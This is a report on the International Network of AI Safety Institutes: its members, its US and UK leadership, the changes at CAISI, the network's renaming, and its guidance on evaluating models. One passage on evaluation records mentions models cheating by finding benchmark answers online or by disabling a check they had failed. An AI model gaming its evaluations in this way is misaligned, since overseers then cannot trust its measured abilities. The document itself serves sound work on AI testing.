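# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes: its chairs, members and representatives

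## How the Network was formed and who its ten members are

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that test advanced AI systems and compare their testing methods. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The plan for the Network came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

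### What AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson divide the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Institute staff study how AI models behave and how to make them reliable. They test new models, sometimes before release, and write guidelines for companies and public agencies. Most institutes cannot enforce rules. Among the Network's members, only the European AI Office, which represents the EU, is also a regulator.

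Governments wanted this expertise in-house because they had depended on the developers for it. Until late 2023, companies briefed officials on the potential risks of their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, companies agreed to independent testing, and the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea then announced plans for institutes.

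Most of the new institutes were small. In late 2024 CSIS put the typical budget at around $10 million a year and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people. The British institute had a much larger budget, about £50 million a year. Governments also placed their institutes in different kinds of organisation. The American one belonged to a standards agency, the Japanese one to an agency for promoting information technology, and the Singaporean one to a university research centre.

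One argument for cooperation is that institutes with small budgets can divide up the research instead of each paying for all of it. CSIS added that governments had no shared understanding of what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, or of the steps a proper test involves. Companies that had to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would face high costs, and some might not enter those markets. Several governments had already begun to cooperate in pairs. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom signed an agreement between their institutes in April 2024.

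Shortly before the first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), three researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), set out some reasons for caution in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They pointed out that companies voluntarily let institutes test their models, and might be less willing if the results went to many governments. Some results, such as those on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, also bear on national security. The researchers therefore recommended that companies' confidential information and early access to models stay within agreements between a company and a single institute, and that the Network focus on methods, standards and less sensitive findings.

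### From Seoul to San Francisco

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published the same day. Most of the statement concerns cooperation in general. The signatories listed steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and jointly creating tests. They mentioned the network only in the last paragraph, where they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They set no date for it and did not say who the partners would be.

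The UK government's press release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that the agreement, the Seoul Statement, had "committed nations to work together" to launch the network. This is firmer than the text supports, because the Statement expresses an ambition and places no obligation on anyone.

The United States took the practical initiative. Also on 21 May, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced that her department and its AI Safety Institute (US AISI) would "help launch" a global scientific network building on the Seoul Statement. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the network would extend the US AISI's existing work with the institutes of the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office. Raimondo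 promised a meeting in the San Francisco area later that year. She also stated a political aim, that the rules on AI should come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

The first list of members followed in September 2024, when Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, announced the San Francisco meeting. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce...* (2024) names ten "initial members", each of which was to send technical experts from its AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The alternative was needed because several of the ten had no institute at the time.

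The members met on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a technical working meeting in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024), its fact sheet on the event. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network joined the members' experts to discuss AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment for advanced systems. The members had already agreed that such risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Three of the institutes had also run a first joint test of a model.

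### Two lists that do not match

The governments that signed in Seoul are not quite the ones that became members.

| Government | Signed the Seoul Statement, May 2024 | Member at the launch, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Italy | Yes | Only through the EU |
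| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes |

The official announcements do not explain the difference. CSIS wrote that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage, which makes it sound as if Kenya took a place meant for Germany or Italy, but no official text describes such an exchange. Kenya is the only African member, and the members' promise to involve countries "in all regions of the world" may have counted in its favour, though this is a guess.

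*Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute", Fox and Leicht, 2025) attributes Germany's absence from the Network to its lack of an institute. Philip Fox and Anton Leicht, of the German think tank Kira Center, were arguing for Germany to create one, so the explanation suited their case. The lack of an institute cannot fully explain Germany's absence, because Australia and Kenya are members and had no institute either. In late 2024 neither had clearly said whether it would set one up. France, also a member, had only a testing programme at two research institutions, without official status as an AI safety institute.

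The explanation is more convincing when the EU's seat is taken into account. Germany had no institute, but the European AI Office already represented it, whereas Australia and Kenya would have had no representation without their own seats. France was also represented through the EU, but it had a programme that could take part. No government has confirmed this reading.

The German government has not given its own explanation of why Germany did not take part in the network. In July 2025 it answered questions from members of parliament about risks from AI (Bundesregierung, 2025). It mentioned the plan made in Seoul and added that research programmes and supervisory authorities could contribute to such a network alongside safety institutes. On that view, Germany could have taken part without an institute. The members of parliament had not asked why it didn't.

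Taking part through the EU also differs from having a seat. Fox and Leicht noted that the AI Office has no mandate on national security, where much of the most sensitive testing lies.

### A forum without rules

In San Francisco the members issued a mission statement under the name of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They set themselves four areas of work:

- **Research:** advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the most relevant results.
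- **Testing:** building common best practices, which may include joint tests and the exchange of results from tests at home.
- **Guidance:** developing shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** giving countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools.

All four carry the qualification "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides for itself how much to share.

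The members called the Network a "forum". Neither the Seoul Statement nor the mission statement provides for a secretariat, a budget, voting rules or a way to admit new members. NIST said in its fact sheet that the members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" in San Francisco, but the members' later announcements, including those of December 2025 and July 2026, contain no such rules. Adan and colleagues thought the Network was best understood as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". The British and American institutes did the organising, with help from other departments such as the US State Department, and their governments paid for it.

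When the Network launched, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The money was not for the Network itself, and each donor kept control of its own share. South Korea, for instance, promised $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme, and the Knight Foundation, an American charity, promised $3 million.

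### Who should lead, and who should get in

Since the founding texts left these matters open, analysts tried to fill the gap before the first meeting. CSIS described the arrangement at the time as one in which nobody led and members acted by consensus or simply opted in to projects. It saw a drawback in every way of running the group:

- Consensus builds goodwill, but makes it hard to take meaningful action together.
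- A single permanent leader may seem unfair to the rest.
- A rotating leader can be ineffectual, and for its term may favour its own interests.

CSIS proposed that members contributing more money, staff and expertise should have a greater say in the Network's direction, which would also give the others a reason to invest more. It expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge. It wanted the United States to aim for the leadership, but to earn it by committing resources "rather than merely insisting on leading".

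The proposal is attractive for a group that has no budget and depends on what its members volunteer, but it does not resolve the complaint about fairness. A country with a small institute cannot match the British budget, and the paper contains no method for weighing money against other contributions, such as expertise in testing models in several languages. The paper is also written from an American point of view. One of its arguments for US leadership is that the Network's practices will mainly affect US companies, and Microsoft funded the paper.

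Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United Kingdom and the United States, and one to three further places that other members would fill in turn. It would organise the work and help members share information without becoming a centre of power itself. They mentioned other options for later, including a secretariat inside a single institute, one inside an international organisation such as the OECD, and full rotation as in the G7. Like CSIS, they gave the two largest institutes a central place, but they left some room for the others.

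According to both proposals, a larger group has more legitimacy and resources, while a smaller one can more easily agree and do advanced technical work. CSIS favoured opening the Network to more countries, provided each applicant first showed it could contribute. Countries without that capacity could work with the Network through bodies such as the OECD or the G20.

Adan and colleagues preferred three tiers. Core members, with established institutes or equivalent bodies, would vote and lead working groups. Associate members, whose governments were only beginning to work on AI safety, would join working groups but not vote. Observers, which could include companies, universities and international organisations, would contribute to particular projects.

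The tiers were partly a way to deal with China, which is important in AI development but might not be wanted as a full partner by the United States and its allies. China could become an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could become observers. Companies could be observers at most, because a larger role might let the industry influence the bodies that test its products. Among the existing members, Kenya and perhaps Australia would probably have entered as associates without a vote under the scheme's criteria.

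The members did not publicly adopt either scheme. They chose one chair, the US AISI, and the official lists name all ten members without ranking them.

### Membership since the launch

The membership appears not to have changed by December 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), which announced the Network's new name, lists the same ten members, as does the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published in July after a meeting in Seoul.

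Germany is the most likely country to become the eleventh member. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish a German AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute is starting as a "virtual" institution in Berlin that draws on staff and resources at two existing agencies, the cybersecurity authority and the Federal Network Agency. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany intends the institute to join the network. The network has no published admission procedure, so it is unclear whether Germany would need the consent of all ten members or only an invitation from the coordinator.

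## The United States as first chair and later as a member

The Network's first chair was an institution, the US AISI. Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute when the Network launched in November 2024. Because the institute held the chair, her departure a few months later did not by itself leave the position vacant.

### What the institute did as chair

The founding texts do not list the chair's duties, so the role has to be judged by what the US institute did. Its main act was convening the San Francisco launch, which the Commerce and State Departments hosted together. It also led the first joint testing exercise with the British and Singaporean institutes.

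Much of the launch concerned synthetic content (text, images, audio and video generated by AI). The members outlined a shared research agenda on its risks, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. They asked scientists to study how robust current methods of marking or tracing such content are, look for new methods, and develop safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material. The US AISI published its own guidance at the same time, with voluntary measures for reducing these harms.

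At the network's launch, the US government also announced a new taskforce on AI and national security, in which the other members had no part. According to NIST's fact sheet, the US AISI would lead the taskforce, with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and other bodies. They would test models for dangers such as help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

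NIST gave an economic reason for the Network as well. It hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

### Who pledged the $11 million

The US government itself pledged only about a third of the research money announced at the launch.

| Funder | Pledge in US dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | 3.8 million | For the 2025 fiscal year |
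| Knight Foundation | 3 million | No period given |
| South Korea | 1.8 million | Each year for four years, 7.2 million in all |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | 1.42 million | Each year |
| AI Safety Fund, a non-profit backed by AI developers and philanthropies | 1 million | No period given |
| Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation | 0.25 million | For 2025 |

These pledges total $11.27 million if only one year of South Korea's contribution is counted, or $16.67 million if all four years are included. The published figure therefore appears to cover roughly the first year.

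The amount for synthetic content was probably smaller than the headline figure, because USAID intended its $3.8 million for "safe and responsible AI" in the countries where it worked, and research on synthetic content was only one part of that. It is also unclear whether USAID paid the money. Full payment is unlikely because the Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and dismantled the agency during that year, but there seems to be no official statement about this pledge. Without the USAID pledge, the first-year total falls to about $7.5 million.

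### The chairmanship during 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, eleven weeks after the launch and about a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) credits her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and with its cooperation with similar bodies abroad. President Trump, who took office on 20 January, had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. His plans for the institute were unknown, and it is still unclear who ran it in the months after Kelly left.

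Later in February, Fortune (2025) reported on job cuts at NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the cuts. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose its means of spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. The practical change was smaller than his words suggest. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, told the agency's advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research (Burkhardt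 2025, *NIST Announcements*). FedScoop, a news site on government technology, also found the body's main role more or less unchanged, since it would continue to evaluate AI systems' capabilities and vulnerabilities.

The centre's approach to other governments did change. In its current mandate, which NIST sets out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, most tasks are technical:

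- developing voluntary standards and guidelines for security
- making voluntary testing agreements with companies
- evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and checking the latter for hidden malicious behaviour.

The centre must also represent US interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work for US "dominance" of international standards. Its list of duties does not mention the Network. NIST already had some of the concern about foreign rules in 2024, when it wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules, but the proposed remedy then was for governments to align their methods.

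The United States still took part in the Network after the renaming. In July 2025 members met in Vancouver, alongside a large machine learning conference. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a photograph of nine representatives from the nine delegations present, including the American, Mark Latonero. The caption does not include countries or job titles, so it does not show what post he held at the time or who was chair.

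Members other than the United States led the work that the Australian department described. Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, and Singapore and the United Kingdom published the results of a test of AI agents. This is weak evidence that the United States was already less active than at the launch, because the department was mainly reporting Australia's own contributions and may have left out American ones.

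There seems to be no public account of how the US chairmanship ended. By December 2025 the United Kingdom was Network Coordinator. NIST had called the United States the "inaugural" chair, which suggests that the members expected others to follow, but the members did not publish how long its term would last. The United States may have finished an agreed term, given up the role because its priorities had changed, or lost it because other members wanted a different leader. The new American policy makes the second explanation plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

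### Burns, Fall and Raman

By the time most of the upheaval at the American centre came in 2026, the British had taken over as coordinator and the United States had become an ordinary member. That upheaval therefore cannot explain the handover.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department chose someone else. A department official thanked him and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into his tenure. MeriTalk, another news site on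 government technology, cited a Washington Post report that Burns had been asked to resign.

The reason is also in dispute. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis in Transformer, attributes the decision to the White House and, in part, to its dislike of Anthropic. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the Commerce Department did not give it as a reason.

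Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In his April statement to Mitchell, though, the department's spokesman had called Fall the "next Director" and had not mentioned a short term. Derek Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no further details of the circumstances. Khanna cited reports that the White House had also forced Fall out, and asked Lutnick to explain.

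Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the centre. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026) and had taken office at NIST only on 30 June. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director of the centre within weeks, but there was still none on 8 November and apparently none by early December 2026.

### The halt to publishing evaluations

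The Network's members agreed to share their most relevant findings where appropriate, so it matters to the others whether the American centre, CAISI, can publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order.

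Trump had signed that order a week earlier. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to ask them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role. He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

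The halt was not complete. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. CAISI also released an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the reported order.

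Both reports are about Chinese models, so the pause may have applied mainly to American ones, although no published order confirms this. Khanna, citing reports, complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it to study these in its 2025 AI plan.

The Kimi K3 assessment is also the clearest evidence that the United States still did technical work with another member in 2026. The two bodies presented it as their own joint evaluation, not as a Network project, so it does not show how active the United States was in the wider group.

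### Money, influence and the White House

The American centre has little money for a country with so many of the leading AI companies. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. Transformer put the centre's funds for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

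A bill that a House committee considered in June 2026 would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Another draft bill would allow $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

Sources agree less about the centre's influence. Transformer described it as sidelined. Its staff were only marginally involved when the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI release, and nobody in government or at the companies has to follow their advice. Johnson reported in the same month that the White House had made the centre's work one of its main ways of judging which models are a major advance. Both accounts can be true, since officials may rely on the centre's measurements but make the decisions without its involvement.

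On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains. CAISI changed its name again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change.

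The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

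So far the evidence supports the critics' concern more than the other argument. If The Information's dates are right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already involved when the order to stop publishing came in June, and Budd addressed his protest to them. But there is no direct evidence that anyone altered a finding. The centre's regular budget was still $10 million in November, but this is weak evidence for or against the other argument, because Congress sets the budget and the new reporting arrangement was only weeks old.

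The White House officials in charge have since changed as well. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported Cairncross's departure on 20 November. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office until the Senate votes on Kirsten Davies as the permanent successor. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and has coordinated the government's AI policy since October. It is unclear whether he has taken over Cairncross's part in managing CAISSI.

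## The United Kingdom as coordinator, and the change of name

The members settled the handover from the United States to the United Kingdom months before they announced it. Soon after they met in Vancouver in July 2025, the head of South Korea's institute, Kim Myuhng-joo, told MLex, a news service that covers regulation, that the United Kingdom would take over the leadership after November (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members had also discussed a new name in Vancouver, but some of them objected and the proposal failed. They therefore decided the leadership and the name separately, although the public heard of both in the same week of December.

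The US AISI took the chair in November 2024, so Kim's date for the handover, after November 2025, would fit a one-year term. The end of such a term is now the most likely reason the American chairmanship ended, though no published text mentions one. The members may have agreed on the date only after the new administration took office in Washington, so it is still possible that the administration wanted to give up the role.

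Kim confirmed the plan in October. According to Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025), he added that the United Kingdom would co-host a December meeting in San Diego, and that cooperation remained strong despite the changes in US policy. The members met there in the first week of December, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) names only the American centre, CAISI, as host. Either way, the United States was still organising meetings when it gave up the lead.

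### Chair and coordinator compared

The official texts contain little about either role.

| | Chair | Network Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | US AISI | The United Kingdom, through UK AISI |
| Announced | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| Stated tasks | None | Helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI; leading work on best-practice guidance |
| Stated term | None | None, but one text refers to the role "in 2026" |
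| Named successor | None | None |

The first of the coordinator's tasks comes from the UK government's press release of 9 December 2025. The second comes from the UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in which the institute promised more detailed guidance later that year.

Neither text mentions the chair, so it is unclear whether the members abolished that post or only renamed it. MLex's reports of Kim's interviews suggest they renamed it, since they describe the British role simply as leading the group. "Coordinator" does sound more modest, and Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said in the press release that its focus would be on "supporting partners" in developing tests. But the members had never published any powers for the chair, so the change of title involved no visible loss of power.

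The phrase "in 2026" could mean that the British role lasts for one year, or just describe the institute's plans for that year. If the role lasts a year, it is due to pass to another member about now, but by early December 2026 there seemed to be no announcement of a successor.

In its February 2026 statement, NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the Network, although all ten members launched it together. NIST did not mention the British role. It said that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would keep arguing for US interests there. No other member has described its participation this way in the Network's joint texts.

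### How "safety" left the name

The British government was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, which the government called a "reset" (UK government, 2025). The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* that the two changes had led to speculation about the Network's direction by the time its members travelled to Vancouver.

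The proposal to rename the Network followed from those two changes. Kim did not publicly identify the members that blocked it in July or give their reasons, and no other source seems to do so. Members whose own institutes kept "safety" in their names had an obvious motive, but that is not evidence that any of them objected. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had the word in their names a year later, and so did Kim's own in 2025.

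By December the objectors had given way. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, first reported the name change on 8 December, citing a draft document that described a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. UK AISI confirmed the change the same day in a statement reproduced in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The government published its press release the next day.

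Officially, the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The press release also connects testing to economic growth, on the grounds that people must trust AI before they will adopt it and that adoption brings jobs and new businesses. It does not explain why "safety" was dropped. Kim likewise told MLex that the main purpose was to realign priorities with rapid changes in AI. However, Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, also reported that the change followed "UK-led calls" to move away from the old label.

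That detail supports the interpretation in Hersey and Yoo's headline, that the Network was the latest body to drop the word "safety", after its two largest members. The official reason may also be true. Unlike Britain, which chose "security", the Network chose "measurement, evaluation and science", which describes what the institutes do without naming the danger they are meant to guard against. Members that disliked the July proposal may have found this easier to accept, though it is not known whether that proposal used the same words.

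### The British office-holders

Oliver Ilott, the founding director of UK AISI, represented the United Kingdom at the Network's Vancouver meeting in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry names him in the caption to its group photograph, and he is the only British official whom a published source places at a particular Network meeting. A month later he became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute. The UK government's *Ollie Ilott*, an official biography, lists the institute among his responsibilities in that post.

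Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in autumn 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step away from safety. Beaumont was in charge when the United Kingdom became coordinator in December 2025 and when the members met in Seoul in July 2026, but the published accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings do not list attendees.

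The government advertised for a permanent director in June 2026. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI* describes an institute of about 200 people with two equal leaders. A chief research officer is responsible for the science, while the director handles policy, national security and operations, and represents the United Kingdom in "multilateral initiatives". The advertisement does not name the Network, but under this arrangement the director would normally speak for the country there. The government expected the new director to stay for at least three years.

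Henry de Zoete got the job in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. De Zoete knows the Network's origins at first hand, because he advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024, when the government set up the institute, and was one of the two lead British negotiators for the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. No source yet records him at a Network meeting.

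Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, also had the title of chair in June 2026, but of UK AISI, not the Network. The institute's website listed him alongside Beaumont.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the coordinator role, said that the Network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress" and that Britain would "lead from the front". Narayan was a junior minister at DSIT from 7 September 2025 until 20 July 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished the department, kept Narayan as AI minister and gave him a seat in the cabinet.

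Accounts differ slightly on where DSIT's work went. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* describes a merger into one new department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says in more detail that Burnham split the work three ways and placed AI with the Cabinet Office and a new office serving the prime minister. Narayan works from the Cabinet Office, which fits the second account. UK AISI presumably moved there too, though there seems to be no official statement about it.

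### Eight practices and five questions

The Network published its first text under the new name on 13 February 2026. The text resulted from the San Diego meeting and is about evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do. The members agreed on eight practices.

Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and report each test separately. They should match the conditions to the purpose, because testing the most a model could do requires different settings from testing how it performs in ordinary use. Even with little money, they should check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. They should also state how uncertain the results are and write the main findings so that policymakers can follow them. They should consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard may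 not work the same way in all of them.

Few specialists would dispute any of this. The harder matters are in the five questions that the members left open:

- Should every evaluation start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators test first when time and money are short?
- How much should they publish, if details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability?
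- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it?

The question about risk models is relevant to the dispute over the name. Some outside evaluators use such models so that their tests address concrete dangers. Others at the meeting noted that many evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), do not measure risk. The Network, under its new name, left undecided whether evaluations must be linked to harm, though a group with "safety" in its title might have been expected to insist on that link.

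NIST called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said it reflected much of CAISI's work, including draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The United States evidently still influenced the content under British coordination.

### The best practice document of July 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would next meet at the India AI Impact Summit, to agree priorities for the next phase of their work. In July they met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, with companies and civil society groups. By then they had completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and covers existing tests that a computer can grade, often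 with the help of another language model.

One recommendation deals with a mistake that the document describes as among the most common and consequential. Evaluators usually try several ways of wording a task, because a badly worded prompt can make an able model look weak. If they choose the wording that works best on a set of questions and then report the score on those same questions, the score will probably be too high. The document therefore advises them to divide the questions into three separate sets:

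- two to five questions for first experiments
- about 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings
- about 20 to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at beforehand.

With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for experiments, 146 for adjustment and 50 for the final score. Scoring on only 50 questions makes the result less precise. If a model answers half of them correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 if all 200 had counted. The document describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for adjustment.

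The document also says evaluators can have a language model grade responses to questions with no single correct answer, using a detailed marking scheme. It recommends comparing the model's marks with those of human graders on a representative sample, and warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know.

Evaluators should keep full records too, including every input and output, the grader's record, the model version and the settings. Someone who reads these records may notice cheating that an average score can hide, such as a model finding the benchmark's answers online or disabling a check it had failed.

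These instructions are much more specific than the February list, and an evaluator could follow them, but they are less original. The document refers readers to NIST's draft guidance for detail on almost every step and also draws on British and Singaporean material. The members present it as a complement to such work, aimed at newer testing organisations.

It does not cover how to design a new test, interpret the results or probe a model's safeguards. Nor does it cover how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. It does not deal specifically with AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, although the members had already run a joint testing exercise on agents in 2025. The document refers readers to other sources on those subjects and says the Network may address them later.

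### How far the work changed

The Network worked on testing methods from the start. In the first joint testing exercise, in 2024, three of the institutes tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. NIST reported at the time that small differences in method could affect the results. The 2026 guidance largely responds to that problem.

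Other parts of the original programme are harder to find. The Network's founding *Mission statement* referred to a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", and AI-generated content was a main subject at the launch. The members published a research agenda on AI-generated content as late as July 2025, but neither of the two joint texts of 2026 covers it. The Network seems to have narrowed its public work to one of its original four areas at about the time it changed its name, although members may be continuing the rest without publishing it.

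The Network's guidance shows less sign of the move towards security that Kim described in October 2025, when he said institutes were turning from theoretical threats to malicious uses of AI. It mentions cyber misuse only as one possible reason for a test. Kim's description may still be true of individual institutes.

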